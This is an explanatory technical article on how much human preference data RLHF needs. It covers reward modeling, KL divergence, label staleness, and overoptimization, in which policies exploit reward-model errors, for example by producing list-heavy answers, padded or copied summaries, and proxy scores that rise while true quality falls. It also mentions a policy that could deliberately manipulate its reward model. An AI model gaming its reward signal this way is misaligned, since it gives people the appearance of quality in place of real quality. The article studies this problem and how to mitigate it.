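# How Much Fresh Human Feedback Training Needs as Optimization Increases

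## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a summary is faithful or a reply is helpful.

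The second model exists because human judgment is expensive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots, where training can take thousands of hours of play, too much for a person to rate. Their contractors compared short clips covering less than 1% of the agents' behavior, and a model extended those judgments to the rest. The same method lets language models train on many more answers than people label. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a summarizer at OpenAI with 60,000 human labels and 2 million sampled answers, or about 33 answers per label.

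A team that has paid for 50,000 comparisons therefore wants to know how long it can train on them before it must buy more. Stopping too early wastes labels, but if training continues too long, the language model learns to exploit the second model's mistakes. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias wrote in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that this question was still unsettled, because earlier researchers had measured how far training can go but had not cleanly worked out how that limit depends on the number of labels.

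### From a comparison to a policy update

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, follow one comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma." The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The person preferred the second, and that choice is one preference label. These answers came from different models, but in an ordinary RLHF run both come from the model being trained, which researchers call the policy because it assigns probabilities to possible answers.

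The label records only that one answer beat another, and both may have been poor. To get from such choices to scores, researchers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

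Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 2 and the Zuma answer scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, that a person picks the Ramaphosa answer. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73. A difference of 3 would give about 0.95.

The reward model supplies these scores. It is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to give high probability to the choices people made, by reducing the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the person picks Ramaphosa and 1.31 if the person picks Zuma. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference also has a larger magnitude in the second case, 0.73 compared with 0.27. A label that the reward model already predicts with confidence therefore changes it very little.

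After many thousands of comparisons the reward model can score any answer, including answers no person has read. That score is the proxy reward. The policy now writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The usual algorithm in early systems was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes at each step. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts, also subtracted a penalty from the score:

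R = r − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to answer y for prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the current policy writes an answer three times as often as the starting policy did, the logarithm is 1.1, and a β of 0.05 takes 0.055 off the score. The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of answers the reward model was trained on.

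Some teams skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO). Standard DPO is based on the same Bradley-Terry formula.

### How far the policy has moved

The average of that log ratio, taken over the answers the trained policy writes, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over y from π of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

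KL divergence is zero when the trained policy is identical to the starting policy. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and at 1 nat a typical answer from the trained policy is about 2.7 times as probable as it was at the start. Researchers use KL divergence as the main measure of optimization pressure, meaning how hard training has pushed the policy towards a high proxy reward.

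The simplest way to apply such pressure involves no training of the policy at all. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The selection amounts to a new policy, and the standard expression for its distance from the old one is:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

We can derive the KL divergence by ranking all possible answers by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n answers lands at position u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws, which is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

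For n = 10 the formula gives 1.40 nats, for n = 100 it gives 3.62, and for n = 1,000 it gives 5.91. The number of samples needed grows quickly with distance. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) increased the samples per prompt from 1,000 to 60,000, which raised the distance only from about 6 nats to about 10.

Many papers treat the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound in a different way. Beirami and colleagues' counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the developer draws, but the formula gives 1.40 nats at n = 10. The formula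 is accurate when n² times the probability of the likeliest answer is far below 1. At n = 1,000, every answer must therefore have a probability far below one in a million, which is a reasonable assumption for a paragraph of text but false for a yes-or-no reply.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, so a figure such as "6 nats" means little unless the reader knows which method produced it. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. KL divergence rises even when a policy's changes in wording affect neither its proxy reward nor its real quality.

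### Why labels age

The reward model learns from answers produced by the starting policy. As training proceeds, the reward model has to score answers that the starting policy would rarely have produced, and its accuracy falls. This loss of accuracy is called staleness. Ziegler and colleagues gave it in 2019 as the reason to keep collecting labels during training.

Gao and colleagues give the hypothetical example of training data in which the longer answer is always better. The reward model learns that longer is better without limit. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, but the extra length stops helping at some point beyond the range of the data.

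Training also makes the problem worse than random drift would. Liu and colleagues point out that a policy optimized for high scores will concentrate on answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. A reward model can therefore do well on held-out comparisons and still be a bad training target. Eventually this leads to overoptimization, where the proxy reward keeps rising while real quality falls.

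Collecting more labels of the same kind may not be enough, for reasons Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model of limited size cannot match human judgment everywhere, so training finds the best overall fit for the answers in its data. The best fit for the starting policy's answers is generally not the best fit for a later policy's answers, and even unlimited labels from the starting policy would only bring the reward model closer to the former. A model that could represent human judgment perfectly would avoid this problem in theory, but it might need an enormous number of labels to learn about answers the starting policy almost never writes.

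One remedy is to collect on-policy labels, which are judgments on answers from the current version of the policy. Ackermann and colleagues instead kept the old labels and gave more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy was relatively likely to write. On Reddit summaries, with a model of 1 billion parameters, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. It is not clear how much of this came from a better reward model, because their method also measured the KL penalty from a more recent policy instead of the starting one. In a separate single-run test, that change alone, with the old reward model, raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain in that test came from letting the policy move further from its starting point, so the standard settings seem to have limited how much the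 policy could improve using the original labels.

Unfamiliar prompts cause similar problems. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on training reasoning models, describes runs that became unstable or collapsed when the prompts fell outside the reward model's training data. Larger reward models, such as those with 72 billion parameters, held up better. The developers eventually drew their RLHF prompts from the dataset used to train the reward model and removed the mathematics prompts, which had lowered the policy's score on a competition mathematics test by 2%.

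### Three schedules for collecting labels

If labels become outdated, when they are collected matters as well as how many there are. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), compared three schedules for collecting labels under similar conditions. The researchers had 200,000 training prompts, grouped into batches of 64, and collected one comparison per prompt.

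- Offline collection: the starting policy writes every pair of answers. Once all the labels are in, the team fits one reward model, trains the policy against it and stops.
- Iterated collection: the starting policy writes the first 400 batches, which is 25,600 pairs. The team fits a reward model and trains the policy. The new policy writes the next 25,600 pairs, and the team fits a fresh reward model to all 51,200 labels and trains the policy again from its starting point. A full pass through the prompts takes about eight rounds.
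- Online collection: the policy writes 64 pairs, the labels come back, and the reward model and the policy each take a small step. The updated policy writes the next 64 pairs.

These timelines come from simulated labelers, which reply at once. Working with human labelers usually leads a team to collect comparisons in rounds. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) retrained Anthropic's models roughly every week and gave each new version to their crowdworkers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical six-week commercial contract with weekly deliveries, the first mainly for calibration.

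People can supply comparisons continuously during training, and the early work came close to this. Christiano and colleagues trained the policy, collected human comparisons and updated the reward model at the same time. Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model once before policy training began and 19 more times during it, pausing the policy whenever the labelers fell behind. They scheduled three-quarters of the labels remaining at the start of policy training to arrive by its halfway point.

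The names of these schedules are inconsistent and can mislead. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining, and called this "offline." Bai and colleagues did much the same every week and called it "online." Asghari and colleagues use "periodic," while *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses "iterative" for large batches and "sequential online" for an update after every pair. "On-policy" is also used loosely. In reinforcement learning it refers to data from the latest version of the policy, but Lambert notes that people who buy preference data use it for answers from the current family of models.

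### Gold reward models in place of people

To find the point where training starts to do harm, researchers must measure real quality at many stages of many runs. The differences are small, so each measurement needs many human labels. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense with a design that most later studies have copied. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward, as the true measure of quality. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, then optimized against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

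The difference in size between the gold model and the proxy represents the difference between a person and a reward model. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the same reason, Asghari and colleagues built their simulated labeler on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy they were training. These studies use the gold model for measurement, whereas AI feedback uses a model's labels in place of people's to train a real product.

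The design mainly leaves out the inconsistency of human judgment. The gold model of Gao and colleagues produces judgments that are always consistent, while even careful people contradict themselves and each other. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely and found that labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four answers, so guessing would produce 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and with their hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

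Some later experiments add noise by drawing each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. This makes labels inconsistent on close calls, but the noise nearly disappears when one answer is much better, whereas people make mistakes even on easy cases. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so even the clearest comparison gets the expected label only 95% of the time. Labelers also differ in reliability. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the score difference by a reliability factor for each labeler. A labeler with a factor of 0.5 would pick Ramaphosa in the earlier example with probability 0.62 instead of 0.73. They add that a single factor per person may be too crude, because someone can be reliable on one subject but not on another.

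Human standards also change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, culture, expertise and the wording of instructions among the factors that affect judgments, and it treats the drift of labels over time as a separate problem from changes in the policy. A frozen gold model's standards don't drift, so experiments that rely on one capture only how feedback ages as the policy changes. A real team would also face drift in its human labels.

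Errors that labelers share are even harder to handle. Ziegler and colleagues' summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. Labelers rated these summaries very highly, perhaps because some treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Fresh labels from the same people would have repeated the mistake. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup cannot detect this gap between what labelers choose and what people want. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another, in which case a small model could match a gold model's judgments more easily than a person's. A label requirement measured against a gold model is therefore probably closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

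Bai and colleagues tried an alternative that keeps real human labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimized the policy against one model and tracked its score on the other. The two scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples and then diverged, with the model used for optimization giving the higher scores. This test reflects the inconsistency of real human labels, but both halves came from the same labelers and the same set of answers, so it would not reveal a mistake common to both.

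## How far a policy can be optimized on a fixed set of labels

If a team keeps training without collecting more labels, its policy improves for a while. Then the gold reward peaks and falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this curve closely enough to fit equations to it, and most later work on overoptimization builds on their 2022 study.

The researchers' policy had 1.2 billion parameters and answered a broad range of written instructions. They used best-of-n sampling or PPO to optimize it against proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then scored the results with their 6-billion-parameter gold model. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

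One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge," which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. From 30,000 samples, it picked an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer's. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the gold model is sometimes wrong, so the curves below are averages over many prompts.

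### Where the gold reward peaks

KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy, so Gao and colleagues measured distance by its square root, d = √KL. The average gold reward R then followed one curve for each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to the results, with different values for each method and reward model. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

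For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is a gold reward of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Reaching it takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, but 12 samples already give a gold reward of 0.94, three-quarters of the maximum. The gold reward would not fall back to zero until 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. With coefficients like these, a team using best-of-n is more likely to waste computation than to end up with worse answers than it started with.

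For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β times d. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.48, or 20 nats, and the gold reward is 1.79. The peak is hard to locate because it depends exponentially on α/β. If β were 10% lower, the peak would move from 20 nats to 35, whereas the same change in the best-of-n example moves it only from 6.25 nats to 7.7. But the reinforcement learning curve is fairly flat at the top, so a team that trained to 35 nats when the true peak was at 20 would lose only about 5% of the maximum gain.

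Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n equation using data from up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning equation is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it must be wrong near the start of training. The researchers tried a version with a finite slope, but it extrapolated much worse.

The size of the reward model also affects where the peak lies. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every proxy, while β fell steadily as the proxies grew. A larger reward model therefore lets a team train further on the same labels.

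KL divergence is a poor way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning because the two methods move the policy differently. Best-of-n only selects among answers written by the starting policy, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning builds on the previous one, and without a penalty KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A limit of 6 nats taken from a best-of-n experiment could therefore stop a reinforcement learning run far too early. The two methods look more alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy reward, though reinforcement learning begins with a wider gap between the two rewards and eventually reaches a higher gold reward.

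### Noise and extrapolation

Gao and colleagues link α and β to different kinds of error in the reward model. They draw on a classification of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

One kind of error is noise. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed around zero. Choosing an answer with a high proxy reward then means choosing partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The expected gold reward is:

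gold = proxy × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.75 points of gold reward. The gold reward therefore rises more slowly than the proxy reward, but it never falls. In the fitted curves, this kind of noise lowers α.

Noise therefore cannot explain why the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation, which they associate with β. For example, a reward model may keep favoring longer answers after extra length has stopped helping. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind averages out noise but adds little information about answers unlike any in the data.

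This account fits the curves, though the experiments did not measure the two kinds of error separately. A third possible kind of error arises when a feature correlates with quality without causing it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer adds no information. Gao and colleagues expect such errors to look like noise in their results. They also warn that their equations may not hold for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model, which their models were too weak to do.

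### What more labels buy

To measure the effect of labels, Gao and colleagues kept the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. The coefficients changed less regularly with the number of labels than with the size of the reward model, so they gave no equation for labels. Aouad and colleagues later proposed an equation that covers both labels and KL divergence.

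With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. A reward model that guesses has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The researchers also checked whether the small datasets simply gave the reward models too few training steps:

| Training data | Loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
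| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

A team short of labels cannot make up the shortage by reusing the ones it has. The last two rows involve the same number of training steps, but the new comparisons reduced the loss about 14 times as much as the repeated ones. Four passes over the same data also left the gold reward unchanged, while four times as much data raised it substantially.

The figure of 2,000 comparisons is probably specific to this setup. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to start learning. This finding contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues suggest it may be an artifact. Less consistent human labels would probably raise the number needed.

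Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that a team can judge from held-out comparisons how much optimization its reward model will withstand. Reward models with the same held-out loss gave similar gold rewards at 1,000 samples, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, describes an exception. Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score did better on validation tests than models that only give an answer, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, once researchers trained policies against them. Held-out loss may therefore be a fair guide for comparing reward models of the same type, but a poor one for choosing between types.

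### Training without a reward model

Overoptimization also occurs with DPO and similar methods, although they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the penalty on KL divergence and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The runs with the weakest penalties did best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse.

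Gao and colleagues' equation for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the results confirm that win rates rise and then fall but don't establish the exact shape of the curve. Win rates declined less with IPO, which trains toward a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers, than with DPO, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

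Direct methods also make the peak harder to detect. A DPO-trained policy has an implied reward for each answer, proportional to log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), and developers can check how often this reward is higher for the preferred answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that, for DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. A team using these methods needs fresh judgments of the policy's answers to know when to stop training, even if it never trains on those judgments.

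### Stronger KL penalties

The simplest way to keep using old labels is to hold the policy close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues tested several strengths of KL penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy reached, so a penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL divergence. They caution that these results may depend heavily on other training settings.

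A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization can also prevent much of the improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) flipped 25% of their training labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and that penalty considerably reduced the final gold reward.

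A KL penalty discourages every change in the policy, including changes the reward model scores correctly. It can keep a policy from going past the peak, but correcting the errors that put the peak there requires labels on the answers the reward model scores incorrectly.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same labels. Where the labels leave room for several interpretations, different models may settle on different ones, and their disagreement is a warning that a score is unreliable. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores:

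- Mean: use the average score.
- Worst case: use the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted: use the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 3, 3, 3, 2.5 and 0.5, and all give another answer 2.1. The first answer has the higher average, 2.4. But its worst-case score is 0.5, and its uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is 1.93, so both cautious rules rank the second answer higher.

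Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and labels for 46,000 prompts. The five reward models in each ensemble differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Both cautious rules prevented overoptimization, whereas averaging did not when the labels were noisy. In PPO, the cautious rules alone only reduced overoptimization, but adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large.

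These gains were in addition to those from larger reward models and more labels. Going from four reward models to five made little difference, so training a few extra copies provides most of the benefit.

Results with human labels are less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human preferences about summaries and assistant replies. They built some ensembles from models that shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning, as Coste and colleagues had. For others they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, which costs far more but gives more varied reward models. On Reddit summaries, they measured how often the best-of-n answer beat the starting policy's answer:

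| Reward model, 3 billion parameters | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five models with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models pretrained separately | 90% |

The single models had almost identical accuracy on held-out comparisons, yet two from different pretraining runs picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. The labels did not determine which answers were best, and standard accuracy tests did not show this. The win rates in the table may also be too high, because the model that judged the answers was trained on the same human comparisons. A separate judge that was not trained on them found more overoptimization in the reinforcement learning runs.

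An ensemble of reward models fails when all its members make the same mistake. In the human data for assistant replies, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against an ensemble of separately pretrained models, about half of the policy's answers were lists. For summaries, average length doubled, and so did the length of the longest passage copied from the source. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the training data, all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so comparing their scores doesn't reveal the error. More models trained on the same comparisons would probably agree too. To correct the error, people would have to compare some of these list-heavy answers and long summaries with better ones.

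### Pessimistic training

The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules are examples of pessimism, which means giving an answer a lower score when the evidence about it is weak. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that both rules, along with the plain average, are versions of one formula. Writing τ for a constant that controls the degree of caution, the pessimistic score is:

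pessimistic score = −τ log( average of exp(−r/τ) )

The average covers all the reward functions that seem plausible given the labels. When τ is very large, the formula gives the mean score, and as τ approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. In between, it is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule. For the five scores above with τ = 1, the formula gives 1.79 and the approximation gives 1.93.

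Direct methods can also use pessimism. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) points out that ordinary RLHF and DPO both treat a reward estimated from limited labels as if it were exact. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO required some knowledge of the policy that wrote the labeled answers, which a team using someone else's dataset may not have. The 2026 paper presents a version that doesn't need this knowledge.

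Too much caution can limit how far a policy improves. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports experiments in which a standard robust method, which guards against errors in the learned reward, reached a lower peak gold reward than ordinary PPO. By contrast, Coste and colleagues found that their cautious rules always matched or beat a single reward model under PPO. The difference may lie in how wide a range of errors each method guards against. Five reward models trained on the same data give a fairly narrow range, while a broader range can include errors so unlikely that guarding against them holds the policy back.

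Pessimism also steers the policy away from uncertain answers, whether they are bad or excellent. Until someone labels those answers, the policy misses some improvements that people would have welcomed.

### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann and colleagues instead retrained the reward model on reweighted old comparisons. In theory, the right weight for a comparison between answers y₁ and y₂ is:

w = π(y₁|x) π(y₂|x) / ( π₀(y₁|x) π₀(y₂|x) )

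With unlimited labels, these weights give the reward model that best fits human judgment on the current policy's answers. Ackermann and colleagues used about 278,000 comparisons and retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. Retraining twice lengthened a run with a 1-billion-parameter model from 549 to 653 minutes, mainly because of the extra reward model training.

The improvement on Reddit summaries also appeared with other models and labels. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% on summaries and from 66.1% to 69.5% on short chatbot prompts. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The gains from repeated retraining shrank fairly quickly. In a single run with the 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 68.6% after one retraining, 71.7% after two, 74.4% after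 three and 74.9% after four.

The weighting used for these results was very weak. Full weights vary enormously between comparisons, which makes training unstable, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. A comparison that should count a million times as much as another then counts only about 1.4% more. Higher powers, up to 0.03, gave win rates of 70.0% to 74.3% in single runs, compared with 74.4% for a power of 0.001 and 64.4% for ordinary PPO. These experiments therefore show that the whole procedure works, but they give little evidence of how well a full correction would do.

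Using full weights would also require many more labels. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that is proportional to the largest weight. The part of the bound that depends on the number of labels shrinks only with the square root of that number, so if the largest weight doubles, a team needs four times as many labels to keep that part the same.

A standard approximation for the effective number of labels, (Σw)²/Σw², shows how severe the loss can be. If 1% of a team's 50,000 comparisons have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the dataset is equivalent to only about 1,960 equally weighted comparisons. That is close to the number at which the reward models of Gao and colleagues learned almost nothing.

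The theory requires the starting policy to give some probability to every answer the current policy might write. Language models meet this condition because they give every possible answer a probability above zero, but 50,000 comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of those answers. If the current policy has developed a style that appears in none of the comparisons, reweighting them cannot show how people would judge that style.

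## How many labels each step of optimization requires

In the equation Aouad and colleagues proposed, useful optimization grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, so each extra nat of KL divergence multiplies the number of labels a team needs.

### The limit on improvement

Aouad and colleagues reduce the problem to picking one answer from a long list. Each answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, so p measures how much the answers to different prompts overlap. Every labeled answer is a candidate for every prompt if p is 1, but only one in a hundred is, on average, if p is 0.01.

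The team compares M pairs of answers, which it chooses without knowing their rewards or which prompt will come next. The starting policy also picks answers without any information about their rewards, so its average gold reward is μ. The trained policy can use the labels, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K. Its gain, meaning its average gold reward minus μ, then has this limit:

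gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The smaller of the two quantities in the braces sets the limit. With 50,000 comparisons and p = 1, the second quantity is 11.5. A policy at 4 nats can therefore gain at most 2.83σ, and more labels would not raise that limit. For a policy at 20 nats, the number of labels limits the gain to 4.80σ.

### Why the limit holds

The part of the limit that involves K follows from a general fact about any two probability distributions P and Q and any function f:

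average of f under P ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log( average of exp(f) under Q )

To prove it, we multiply Q by exp(f) and rescale the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. The KL divergence of P from this new distribution equals the right-hand side minus the left-hand side, and a KL divergence is never negative.

Now let P be the trained policy, Q the starting policy, and f the reward minus μ, multiplied by some positive number t. The left-hand side is t times the gain. The starting policy picks answers without regard to reward, so the rewards it collects are normally distributed, and the last term equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives:

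gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where each of the two terms equals σ√(K/2), so the tightest bound is σ√(2K).

For the part that involves M, note that M comparisons include at most 2M different answers. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so picking an unlabeled one gives an average gain of zero. The policy therefore cannot do better than someone who knows the exact reward of every compared answer, picks the best relevant one, and falls back on a random answer if they are all below average. Call this person's gain Z. Whichever answer is best, exp(tZ) is no larger than 1 plus the sum of exp(t(reward − μ)) over all the relevant compared answers. There are at most 2pM of those on average, so:

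average of exp(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2)

The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Taking logarithms and dividing by t therefore gives:

average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The second half of the proof doesn't depend on the labels' values, so it holds for noisy labels as well as perfect ones. It also allows for M comparisons revealing the exact rewards of 2M answers. Real comparisons reveal much less, so the resulting label count is a minimum.

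### Turning the limit into a label budget

Labels stop being the binding limit once log(1 + 2pM) reaches K. With p = 1, that happens at about M = e^K/2.

Aouad and colleagues also describe a way of using labels that achieves the same kind of growth. They use M comparisons to rank about √(2M) answers, comparing every pair. For each prompt, the policy draws up to e^K of the relevant ranked answers at random and returns the best one. Picking the best of s answers moves the policy by at most log s nats, and for large s the best of s normally distributed rewards is about σ√(2 log s) above average. With 50,000 comparisons, they can rank 316 answers, enough for 5.8 nats. Making full use of K nats requires e^K ranked answers, or about e^(2K)/2 comparisons.

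| KL divergence | Upper limit on gain | Minimum labels | Labels for a full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nats | 2.8σ | 27 | 1,500 |
| 6 nats | 3.5σ | 200 | 81,000 |
| 8 nats | 4.0σ | 1,500 | 4.4 million |
| 10 nats | 4.5σ | 11,000 | 243 million |
| 12 nats | 4.9σ | 81,000 | 13 billion |

Under the model's assumptions, the true requirement lies between the last two columns. The range is very wide because a full ranking uses most of its comparisons on answers that are not near the top. A knockout tournament could find the best of 50,001 answers with 50,000 error-free comparisons, but it chooses later pairs using earlier results, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. The range matters less for a team that already has its labels, because the two formulas for the gain differ only by a factor of about 1.4 for large datasets.

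Each extra nat multiplies the minimum number of labels by about 2.7 (e) and the number needed for a full ranking by about 7.4. Both numbers also rise when prompts overlap less. If p is 0.01 instead of 1, the minimum at 8 nats rises from about 1,500 to about 149,000, and the number needed for a full ranking rises 10,000-fold.

Extra labels therefore bring small returns. If a team with 50,000 comparisons is already limited by its labels, another 50,000 would raise the upper limit on its gain by 3%. Raising the limit by 10% would take about 560,000 comparisons in total. Doubling the limit would require quadrupling the logarithm of M, which means raising M to about its fourth power, so a team with 1,000 labels would need trillions.

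The KL figures in the table assume a policy that uses KL divergence efficiently. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning does not, so a PPO run that reaches 20 nats may not need hundreds of millions of labels.

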